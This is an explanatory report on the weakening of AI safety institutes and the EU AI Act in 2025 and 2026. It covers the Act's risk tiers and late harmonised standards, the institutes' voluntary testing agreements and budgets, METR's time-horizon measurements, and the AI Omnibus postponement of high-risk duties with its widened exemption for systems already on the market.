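# The weakening of AI safety institutes and the EU AI Act in 2025 and 2026

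## What had been built by the start of 2025

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, usually without any power to compel the companies that develop them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. During 2025 and 2026, governments postponed parts of the Act, narrowed others, and changed the names, tasks and funding of the institutes. Critics see these changes as weakening public oversight, while defenders see them as fixing plans that could not have worked on schedule. Much of the disagreement depends on how far the institutes and the Act's implementation, both still incomplete in January 2025, had come when the changes began.

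### The AI Act's tiers and timetable

Most regulators around the world had responded to the spread of AI with ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, but the EU chose binding rules, as the legal scholar Smuha (2025) notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The law firm Skadden's guide, *EU Standardization Supporting the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), lists providers, deployers, importers and distributors among those with duties under these rules, wherever they are based, if they sell an AI system in the EU or use its output there.

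The Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. It bans a few practices, including social scoring and manipulation that causes significant harm. Its main safety duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, as recruitment, credit scoring and border control are, or because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device or a lift, that is already regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and reach an adequate level of accuracy and security. Lighter transparency duties apply to systems such as chatbots, whose users must be told that they are talking to a machine, and to deepfakes, which must be labelled. Most other systems, such as spam filters, carry almost no duties.

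The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. A model is the trained core on which companies build systems, and a single model may end up inside a recruitment tool, a tutoring app and a search engine. Because its developer cannot foresee every use, the Act regulates the model itself. Every developer has to document its model and summarise the training data. Developers of the most capable models, those that pose "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, mitigate risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The details of these duties were still undecided at the start of 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, had until 2 May 2025 to produce a code of practice for their developers. The Washington think tank CSIS observed in *The AI Safety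 Institute International Network* (2024) that almost all of these developers were American.

The original text of Article 113, available in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, set one general date of application for the Act and three exceptions.

| Date | What began to apply under the original timetable |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices; general provisions, including a duty to ensure that staff understand the AI they use |
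| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose AI models; rules on notified bodies; national authorities and EU governance; penalties, except fines on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Everything else, including Annex III high-risk systems, transparency duties and fines on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk systems that form part of Annex I products |

*Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* reproduces the version now in force, which has later dates for both groups of high-risk systems. Even in the original version, the bans took effect six months before the penalties for breaking them, and developers of general-purpose models had duties for a full year before the Commission could fine them. In January 2025 the AI Act was law, but no company had to do anything under it yet.

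### What a high-risk duty needs before it can work

The requirements for high-risk systems are general by design. Article 15, for example, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply the detail by turning legal requirements into technical procedures that an engineer can follow and an inspector can check. A company that follows them gains a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities start by assuming that its system complies. According to the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*, the presumption holds only for standards whose references have been published in the Official Journal, and only for the requirements that those standards cover. The standards are voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow them has to work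 out and defend its own reading of each article, which is harder for a start-up than for a large manufacturer with a compliance department.

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for the standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025, as Skadden reports. Meeting that deadline would have given companies fifteen months to adapt before the first high-risk duties applied. In January 2025 no harmonised standard for the Act existed. Two months later, *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) still had only drafts to analyse. It included interviews with 23 organisations, among them the French model developer Mistral and the German defence company Helsing. By April the target had moved to August 2025, and Euronews (2025) reported that CEN and CENELEC expected to finish in 2026. A Commission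 spokesperson told Euronews that the Commission might consider temporary alternatives to guide companies in the meantime.

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must also show that it meets the requirements, a step the Act calls conformity assessment. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this through internal checks. For Annex I products, the independent body that already examines the product under that product's law also examines the AI component. Providers of biometric systems may do their own checks only if they have applied harmonised standards. Where no standards exist, they must use a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state, so late standards create extra work for assessors. In January 2025 there were no notified bodies under the Act, because the rules for designating them did not apply until August.

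The same was broadly true of supervision. Every member state had until 2 August 2025 to name one authority to designate the assessors and another to investigate systems on the market and order their withdrawal if necessary. The Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines for companies, with practical examples, on which systems count as high-risk. Its guidelines on the prohibitions, a much shorter part of the law, came out on 4 February 2025, two days after the prohibitions began to apply.

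The plan allowed for these gaps. The drafters had staggered the dates so that standards, assessors and authorities would be in place before the duties that relied on them. But the plan was vulnerable to delays in the standards, which depended on committees of experts from 34 national standards bodies. The Commission could ask these experts to hurry but could not replace them at short notice. If the committees ran late, the duties would still take effect on the dates fixed in the Act, and companies would face requirements that nobody had yet turned into practical instructions.

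### The institutes and their tests

The institutes had a different origin and started much faster. In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on the most advanced AI models, with an initial £100 million. That November, when it hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025). *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper, explains that developers themselves were carrying out most evaluations of the leading models, and no government or other outsider could verify the results. Tests related to national security also require secret knowledge that companies do not have. The new body would evaluate models, carry out safety research and share what it learned with policymakers and other countries. It would not be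 a regulator and would have no say over whether a company released a model.

Days later, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) announced in *At the Direction of President Biden* that it would set up an American institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. The institute was to support an executive order on AI that the president had signed that week. It had more of a focus on standards than the British institute. It was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, and to provide environments where researchers could test models. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

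Japan opened an institute in February 2024. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) describe the three as small technical bodies inside government with a narrow focus on advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They regard the lack of powers as partly an advantage, because it spared the institutes some political complications and the procedures that come with coercive authority. The institutes' focus on frontier technical work may also have helped them hire well. The American institute, for example, recruited Paul Christiano, a pioneer of using human feedback to train AI models.

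The core of the work was evaluating models. The British founding paper defines evaluations as systematic assessments of a system's "safety-relevant properties", not as pass-or-fail tests. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a pilot procedure from the first year, which began with automated checks. The model answered sets of questions on subjects such as chemistry, and a second language model graded the answers against criteria written by specialists. In other tasks, the model used software tools to look for a "flag" that testers had hidden in a target computer system. The automated testing took a few days, or up to two weeks with quality checks and a report.

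If the results suggested a worrying gain in capability, specialists spent another week or two trying to elicit more of the model's capabilities and break its safeguards. The most serious findings required several weeks of intensive expert testing, sometimes including an "uplift" study, which compares people using the model for a task to people using only ordinary tools such as internet search.

With all these methods, a model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested, because better prompts, further training or additional software can bring it out. An alarming result is therefore stronger evidence than a reassuring one. UK AISI acknowledged in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, published in November 2024, that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorsed a model as safe. It also withheld some results because they contained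 sensitive material.

### Access by agreement

Testing that takes several weeks can inform a release only if the developer hands over the model that far in advance. No law in either country required developers to do this, so the institutes depended on developers' promises.

The leading companies had pledged to give the British taskforce priority access to their models, and the government asked them to extend this to the institute. After a year, UK AISI had evaluated 16 models, and it named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it. The figure probably includes models already on the market, since the institute regularly tested those too. It had completed "several" tests before release. In the United States, the promises were put in writing. On 29 August 2024, NIST announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in *U.S. AI Safety Institute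 Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release and provided for joint research on risks and how to reduce them. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) pointed out that the memoranda were not legally binding, and NIST did not announce any power to hold back a release.

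Araujo and colleagues suggest that being part of government helped the institutes negotiate voluntary testing, because companies that refused risked stricter rules later. If so, voluntary access was always partly tied to regulation, and it could be expected to become less secure once the threat of regulation receded. CSIS offers a less coercive explanation, that outside testing could become a selling point, as crash ratings from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration did for American cars. The comparison is loose, because that agency publishes star ratings and can order a manufacturer to recall a car, while UK AISI declined to give any model a seal of approval.

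### Money, staff and the international network

Britain spent far more than anyone else. CSIS, citing its own sources, puts UK AISI's budget at about £50 million a year. Araujo and colleagues give £100 million until 2030, but that is hard to reconcile with the institute's founding paper. In that paper, £100 million was only the initial investment, and annual funding was to continue for the rest of the decade as long as the institute still needed it. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024).

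The American institute had $10 million, which four senators welcomed as initial funding in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. Budget slides from NIST (2024) show that the agency was to redirect up to $10 million from its existing research budget, which had shrunk from $890 million to $857 million. NIST's total funding fell by about a tenth that year. The agency had asked for a further $47.7 million for the institute and related AI work in fiscal year 2025, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was still pressing Congress to grant it in January 2025 (*Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, 2025).

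| Body | Money | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | About £50 million a year | More than 30 technical researchers (May 2024) | CSIS; UK AI Safety Institute |
| US institute | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2024 | About a dozen (October 2024) | NIST; Araujo and colleagues |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to set up | About 50 expected in its AI safety unit | Araujo and colleagues; CSIS |
| Canadian institute | C$50 million pledged, period unspecified | Not yet known | CSIS |

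These bodies were each too small to cover every model and every risk, which was one argument for dividing the work. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members first met in San Francisco that November. The members were the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. The network was meant to develop common testing methods and keep members from duplicating each other's research. CSIS found that, as the network began, several members were still hiring, and Kenya and Australia had not said whether they would create an institute. Only the EU was represented by a regulator, the AI Office.

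Both founding governments knew the arrangement needed a firmer legal basis. In November 2024, UK AISI reported that ministers planned to put it on a statutory footing, and called this "a critical step towards giving us the power and independence" that its work required. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) also described the powers as promised but not yet in place.

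Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the signatories of an October 2024 letter urging Congress to authorise the American institute in law before the end of the year. Microsoft also funded the CSIS report that describes the episode. The companies wanted a permanent partner for voluntary standards, so their support is little evidence of how they would have responded to compulsory testing. Congress did not pass such a law in time. The institute entered 2025 with a share of NIST's budget, its agreements with developers and the backing of a presidential order, which President Trump revoked on 20 January.

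## What counts as weakening

"Weakening" can describe a later deadline, a narrower duty, a new mission for an institute or an unfilled vacancy. Political scientists studying cuts to pensions, health insurance and environmental law have faced the same difficulty in defining the term since the 1990s.

### How governments cut policies back

Researchers in this field usually call weakening "policy dismantling", which Gravey and Jordan's *Policy dismantling at EU level* defines as "the cutting, diminution or removal of existing policy". Their account of how politicians do this comes from *Dismantling Public Policy* (2012), edited by Michael Bauer and others. The approach distinguishes four strategies, based on whether politicians have decided to make cuts and whether they want people to notice.

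In active dismantling, politicians cut a policy openly, often because they expect credit for it. In symbolic dismantling, they announce cuts that never follow, commission a report or give the policy a new label. In arena shifting, the government cuts a policy less visibly by transferring it to another body or level of government, possibly with a different budget. Dismantling by default requires no decision, because politicians leave protection as it is while conditions change. A government can combine these strategies. *When the Dismantling of an Ineffective Policy Becomes Increasingly Costly* (Bernauer and Knill, 2012) discusses default, arena shifting and symbolic action, all within German waste policy.

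A symbolic cut can be hard to distinguish from an active one that failed. In 1992 the British government, which then held the EU presidency, drew up a list of 37 directives and regulations to cut back. It wanted to repeal the directive on shellfish waters and weaken five other environmental laws. The Commission, which alone can propose EU legislation, had listed only proposals that had not yet become law. Gravey and Jordan found little dismantling of EU environmental policy between 1992 and 2016. The early attempts were largely symbolic, and later ones failed to win enough support. Some laws that politicians singled out for reform became stricter. Talk of cutting red tape or a new name for an institute is therefore weak evidence that protection has fallen.

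Protection can also fall while the law stays the same. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, calls this policy drift. One of his examples is a 1974 American law that exempted health plans financed directly by employers from state regulation. Few people noticed the clause at the time. Many employers then moved to such plans, after which they only had to block amendments to stay exempt. Hacker distinguishes drift from formal revision of the rules, from conversion, in which the people who run a policy use it for other purposes without changing its rules, and from layering, in which a government adds a new policy on top of the old one.

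Drift and dismantling by default overlap, but drift describes what happens to a policy, and Hacker accepts that it may be inadvertent. Evidence of drift therefore doesn't show that anyone intended it. Drift may also be hard to find in legislation. Gravey and Jordan cite research on American presidents who, without support in Congress, weakened policies through budget cuts and appointments. For the same reason, Lenschow and colleagues (2020), who studied EU environmental policy, advise scholars to watch implementing measures and enforcement.

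### Five forms and what resembles them

**Delay** moves a duty or power to a later date without changing its content. It can be hard to distinguish from the repair of an unworkable timetable, such as one that would impose a duty on companies before anyone had written the standards explaining it. A repair should postpone only the duties that depend on the missing preparation, and the new date should follow from a realistic estimate of when that preparation will be ready. If lawmakers also postpone duties that needed no standard, or move the date again once the standards exist, repair becomes a less convincing explanation. Even a justified delay leaves people without the protection in the meantime.

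**Dilution** makes a duty narrower or less demanding, regardless of when the duty takes effect. Simplification reduces the work of complying without reducing protection. One way to tell them apart is to consider someone the duty protects, such as a job applicant ranked by a recruitment system, and check whether the provider must still do everything that would have prevented or exposed an error. By this test, merging two forms into one would be simplification, but exempting a provider because it is a small company would be dilution. A requirement to register systems is harder to classify, because abolishing it would leave the safety duties in place but make it harder for authorities to learn which systems to inspect.

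A **change of mandate** directs a body to work on different questions, much like what Hacker calls conversion. The old task may survive if another body takes it over and receives the staff, money and legal authority to do it. Without those resources, the transfer is closer to arena shifting. A new mandate can also strengthen work on one risk, such as cyberattacks, while ending work on another, such as discrimination, so any judgment about weakening has to specify the risk.

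**Under-resourcing** means that a body has a duty or power but lacks the means to use it. New public bodies often recruit slowly, so a staff shortage in the first year may be an ordinary delay, and a single headcount cannot show whether it is. If the government has funded the posts and vacancies are falling, delay is the better explanation. Delay becomes less plausible when the same gap persists for years or the government refuses money that the body says it needs.

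**Loss of independence** means that a body's findings, or its ability to publish them, have come to depend on someone with a stake in the result. The AI safety institutes were always part of government, so a minister can set their priorities without interfering with their results. Stronger evidence would be an official changing a finding, someone being dismissed over an unwelcome report, or a body relying on money from the developers whose models it tests. The institutes' reliance on developers voluntarily giving them access to models was already a weakness in January 2025, so it counts as weakening only if it grew.

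### Three baselines

People who agree on what happened may still disagree about whether it was a loss, because they compare it with different baselines. The *promised level* is what the law or the government said would exist by a given date. The *previous level* is what the body or the public had before the change. The *required level* is what is now needed for the task.

The EU's postponement of the high-risk duties is a loss against the promised level but not against the previous one. The original Act would have applied the first of these duties from August 2026, and no company had yet had to comply with them when they were postponed. Whether the delay is also a loss against the required level depends on how many employers, banks and border agencies already use high-risk systems, and how much harm those systems do.

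Each baseline has a drawback. Using the promised level means counting an unrealistic promise as if it had been kept. Under the previous level, it is almost impossible for something that has not yet started to count as weakened. The required level is the hardest to measure, and any new danger can become grounds for a charge of neglect. Hacker warns against assuming that welfare states should automatically adjust to new risks, but he also argues for judging a policy by its own aims. By that standard, the required level is a fair baseline for UK AISI, which the British government founded to test the most advanced models. Those models change every few months, so an institute that could test only the models of 2024 would no longer serve that purpose.

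### A flat budget and longer tasks

If an institute had the same budget in March 2026 as in February 2025, ignoring inflation, its budget was not cut from its previous level. Judging whether it meets the required level takes a measure of how much harder the institute's work has become. One candidate is the length of the tasks that AI models can complete.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives them a suite of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It then fits a curve for each model, in which the probability of success on a task of length *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β). METR calls *h* the model's 50% time horizon, because the probability is one half when *t* equals *h*. β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the horizon of Claude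 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, at 60 minutes. In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon to be at least 16 hours. METR added the model to its running list, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that May.

The reported figures imply that the horizon grew at least sixteenfold in about thirteen months. But the confidence interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes, so growth to 16 hours could be anywhere from ninefold to thirtyfold, even before allowing for error in the later figure. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, so that error is probably large. The set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human completion times for only five.

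In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) found that the choice of tasks alone could often shift an estimate by a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the public tasks, for instance, reduced the horizon of another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, from about 12 hours to just over 7. METR also probably overestimated the length of some of the longest tasks, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. One rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a correction of zero or of 60%.

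The measure is also easy to misread. One of its main authors explained in a METR (2026) note that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks in human working time, not how long an AI system can work independently. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and results from ordinary work are less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the company's research tasks of two to four hours and 35% of those of four to eight hours.

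On 20 November, METR published a new evaluation, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which described these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The evaluation added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models continued to improve quickly on tasks with checkable answers, but METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

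Even if the sixteenfold figure were exact, testing would not necessarily take sixteen times the resources. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person 16 hours takes an agent much less time. Evaluators can also run many attempts at once. METR makes six attempts at each task, about 1,000 runs in total, which in theory take around a day. In practice an evaluation lasts at least one to two weeks, because equipment fails, tasks need fixing, and several people check suspicious runs for cheating. Most of that work does not grow in proportion to task length.

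Other costs do rise, because someone has to design harder tasks once models can do the old ones. METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that even its enlarged suite was nearly saturated. To time a two-day task, an evaluator must pay an expert to work on it for two days, perhaps several times. Developers also release models faster than METR can assess them. In May 2026, METR's list had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it cited limited capacity as a reason for such gaps.

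An institute with a flat budget could therefore probably test a smaller share of the newest models' capabilities in 2026 than in 2025. That is a decline against the required level, and an example of drift whether or not the government noticed the gap. The sixteenfold rise does not show how large the shortfall is, which depends on the institute's own costs per evaluation and the number of models it was supposed to cover.

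### Six parts of oversight capacity

An institute or regulator needs more than money. Oversight capacity is a public body's practical ability to learn about a developer's conduct and correct it. It has six parts that outsiders can at least partly measure.

| Part | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Legal powers | What the body can compel a developer to disclose, change or pay, and from what date |
| Money | Annual budget after inflation, and how many years of it the government has guaranteed |
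| Staff | Filled posts, especially technical ones, compared with planned posts |
| Access to models | Number of models tested before release, time allowed, and whether testers can switch off safeguards |
| Independence | Who appoints and can dismiss the head, who pays, and who can alter a finding |
| Publication | Share of results made public, how soon, and who can remove material |

A gain in one part may do little to offset a loss in another. A regulator with the power to demand documents still needs engineers who can understand them, and a well-funded institute learns little about an unreleased model if the developer won't share it.

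Assessors with extensive access to a company may also be unable to publish much of what they learn. METR had such access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which important evidence was missing, but readers could not check that evidence. METR is a private organisation, but a public institute that tests models by agreement can end up in the same position.

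The five forms of weakening affect different measures on this list. Delay and dilution mainly reduce legal powers, while under-resourcing reduces money and staff, and therefore the number of models a body can examine. A change of mandate may leave all six measures unchanged. An institute could keep its budget, its researchers and its agreements with developers and still stop studying a risk, so anyone using the list has to apply it to each risk separately.

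## Delay: the postponed rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act's main safety duties, those for high-risk systems, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect and postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The law also made substantive changes, but it was urgent because, without the postponement, any company launching a recruitment or credit-scoring system in the EU from August onwards would have had to follow the original rules.

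### Late standards, guidance and authorities

The European Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025. Its consultations had shown that there were no harmonised standards for the high-risk requirements and that member states were late in naming their authorities and assessors. It warned that these problems could significantly raise compliance costs for businesses and public bodies.

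CEN and CENELEC had already missed their April 2025 deadline for the standards. According to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, the committees handling the proposal accepted in March 2026 that key standards might not be ready by 2 August. In June 2026, Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light from European Parliament's competent committees* still described the aim as postponing the duties until the necessary standards were available.

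The Commission was running late too. Recital 40 of the AI Omnibus also mentions delays to common specifications and guidance, which are both the Commission's work. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards do not arrive, and companies that follow them get the same presumption of conformity. The Commission also owed companies guidelines, by 2 February 2026, on which systems count as high-risk. In June the compliance software company iubenda reported in *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* that the Commission had extended its consultation on high-risk classification to 23 July, almost six months after the guidelines were due. The postponement does not cover Article 6(5), which sets the February deadline.

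Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. The Commission's proposal refers to "delays in designating national competent authorities", but neither it nor the final law gives the number of countries that were late. That number matters for judging the argument, because the Commission could have taken the late states to court and kept the date if there were only three of them. If twenty of the 27 were late, companies in most of the EU would have had duties but no authority to enforce them or answer questions.

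Even then, a missing authority is a weaker reason for delay than a missing standard. A software company can test its data for bias before the authority exists, and the authority can check the records later. The governments responsible for naming the authorities also sit in the Council, which approved the postponement, so any government that had missed its deadline helped decide the consequences.

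The delay also applies to duties that the technical standards were not going to cover. It postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which set out duties for the organisations that use these systems as well as the companies that build them. Under Article 26, for example, an employer must inform workers before using a high-risk system on them at work. Employers can do that without a standard from CEN and CENELEC. The best reason for postponing this duty too is that employers may not know whether a borderline system is high-risk until the guidelines appear, but Annex III explicitly lists software for deciding on promotions and dismissals.

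### From a readiness test to fixed dates

Under the Commission's proposal, the high-risk duties would have started only after it had formally decided that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. They would have applied to Annex III systems six months after that decision and to Annex I products twelve months after it. If the Commission decided too late or not at all, the duties would have started anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

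If the Commission had made its decision on 1 January 2027, the duties for a recruitment system would have started on 1 July 2027, five months before their final date, and those for a medical device on 1 January 2028, seven months before theirs. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference to Annex III systems, because their final date would have come first.

This design tied the length of the delay to its stated cause, but it also gave the Commission wide discretion. The supporting measures could be standards, common specifications or the Commission's own guidelines, so the Commission could have started the countdown before CEN and CENELEC had finished, or waited for documents that companies did not need. A company planning a product for the autumn of 2027 could not have known which rules would apply at launch.

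The Commission prepared the proposal quickly, publishing it five weeks after its call for evidence on the wider package of digital reforms closed on 14 October 2025. The call drew 513 responses. The Commission published a staff working document on the reasons and expected savings, but no impact assessment. It argued that the amendments were technical and that there were no policy options "that could meaningfully be tested and compared". But a fixed date was one such option, and Parliament chose it four months later.

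On 18 March 2026, the European Parliament's committees on the internal market and on civil liberties adopted their position by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. They accepted the postponement but removed the readiness test, so the duties would start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 whether or not the Commission considered the standards ready. Parliament gave predictability and legal certainty as the reasons. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative and one of the two members leading the negotiations, wanted "predictable, stop-the-clock, simplified rules" and said companies needed to know whether they were high-risk.

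Parliament gained certainty by fixing the two dates at the latest the Commission's plan would have allowed. If CEN and CENELEC finish the standards early, companies will have more time to prepare, but job applicants and patients will not get the Act's protection any sooner, as they might have under the Commission's plan. That earlier protection was uncertain, though, because the Commission had been late with its own guidelines and its proposal did not oblige it to declare readiness early.

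EU lawmakers were trying to finish the rest of the procedure before 2 August. The Council had agreed its negotiating position (its "general approach") on 13 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament adopted position on Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The full Parliament adopted its own position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). Negotiators for the two institutions reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May. The Committee of the Regions, an EU advisory body, adopted its opinion that same day, too late to influence the deal.

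Digital Watch reported in *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) that member states' representatives confirmed the text on 13 May. Parliament's two committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions. The full Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Support among those taking part fell from 89% in March to 65% in June, almost entirely because of abstentions. Members were voting on the whole law, including a new ban on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, so the result does not show how many objected to the delay.

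The Council adopted the law on 29 June at a meeting of employment, social affairs and health ministers in Luxembourg, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). The presidents of Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. It took effect three days later, a little over eight months after it was proposed.

### The new timetable

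| Rule | Original date | Commission's proposal | Date now in force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for Annex III high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Six months after a readiness decision, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Duties for Annex I high-risk products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after a readiness decision, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
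| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| At least one national regulatory sandbox | 2 August 2026 | No change | 2 August 2027 | 12 months |
| Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | No change | 2 August 2030 | None |
| Ban on AI-generated non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | Not in the original Act | Not in the proposal | 2 December 2026 | New rule |

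Recital 40 justifies separate dates for the two groups of high-risk systems by citing the difference between their original dates. But that gap has shrunk from twelve months to eight, because Annex III systems, which rank job applicants, score borrowers and help border officials, received the longer postponement. The recital describes the new dates as giving companies the "necessary time", but the dates are not based on any estimate of when the standards will be ready or how long companies need to apply them.

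Article 50(2), the marking rule, requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. It has little to do with the high-risk standards. Systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from the start, but older systems got extra time. The Commission wanted six months and Parliament's committees wanted three. The law gives four, although *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's press release on the adoption, describes the period as three months. The short delay was meant to let providers adapt their products, and the rule then applied to every older system from a fixed date.

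A regulatory sandbox is a controlled setting in which a company can develop and test an AI system under an authority's supervision before selling it. Parliament and the Council added an extra year to set up the national sandboxes, which the Commission had not asked for. The law's recitals on sandboxes do not explain why. A sandbox needs a working authority to run it but does not depend on harmonised standards, so delays in setting up those authorities are the most likely reason. The new timetable may benefit companies in one respect, because sandboxes must now open four months before the Annex III duties begin instead of on the same day, which leaves at least a little time to practise.

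### Systems sold before the deadline

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Plenary round-up* (2026) described the June vote as postponing parts of the Act "without impacting its core provisions". This description is accurate for the wording of the high-risk requirements, most of which will be the same in December 2027 as they would have been in August 2026. However, it omits the effect of Article 111(2), the rule on systems already on the market when the duties begin.

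Under this article, the Act applies to the operators of an older high-risk system "only if" the system's design changes significantly after the start date. Operators include both the provider who sells a system and the employer or bank that uses it. The Act's outright bans still apply to them, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Other older systems have no deadline, so a private company can keep using one without meeting the high-risk rules for as long as the design stays essentially the same.

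The 2024 Act already contained the exemption, but the AI Omnibus changed its cut-off date. The original article exempted systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026. The new version, which follows the Commission's proposal, exempts systems that were on the market before the high-risk duties start to apply. For Annex III systems, this makes the cut-off sixteen months later, the same delay as for the duties. The change is larger for Annex I products, whose original cut-off was also August 2026, a year before their duties were due to begin. If each group's cut-off is now its own start date, which is the natural reading, theirs moves by two years, to August 2028, although their duties were delayed by only one. Under the original wording, a medical device first sold in January 2027 would have had to comply from August 2027. It is now exempt unless its design changes significantly after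 August 2028.

Recital 39 of the text in the Official Journal of the European Union applies the exemption to a "type and model" of system rather than to individual copies, which widens the exemption's practical reach. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit in the EU before the cut-off, it can keep selling units of the same type and model afterwards without further obligations or certification, as long as the design is unchanged.

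For example, a provider might first sell a tool that ranks CVs for employers in March 2027. Under the original timetable, the Annex III duties would have been in force for seven months by then, and the provider would have had to meet all of them, including the conformity assessment, before selling the tool.

Under the new timetable, the provider has none of these duties in March 2027. The duties begin on 2 December 2027 but apply only to new tools, so this one is exempt because it is already on the market. The exemption also applies when the provider sells the same version to another private employer in January 2028. A competitor that launches a similar tool that month must comply in full.

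If the January 2028 customer is a city council, and the provider intends the tool for public authorities as well as companies, the provider and the council have until 2 August 2030 to comply, more than three years after the first sale.

| Use of the CV-ranking tool | Original dates | New dates |
|---|---|---|
| First sale to a private employer, March 2027 | Full duties | No high-risk duties |
| Same version sold to another private employer, January 2028 | Full duties | Exempt unless the design changes significantly after 2 December 2027 |
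| Version intended for public authorities, used by a city council from January 2028 | Full duties | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |
| Competing tool first sold in January 2028 | Full duties | Full duties |

The wording about public authorities leaves a gap. It covers systems "intended to be used" by them, so a provider could argue that it designed its tool for private companies and that the council bought it off the shelf. If the provider sells to both, the 2030 deadline may indirectly help applicants to private companies, since maintaining a compliant version for councils and an exempt one for companies would cost extra.

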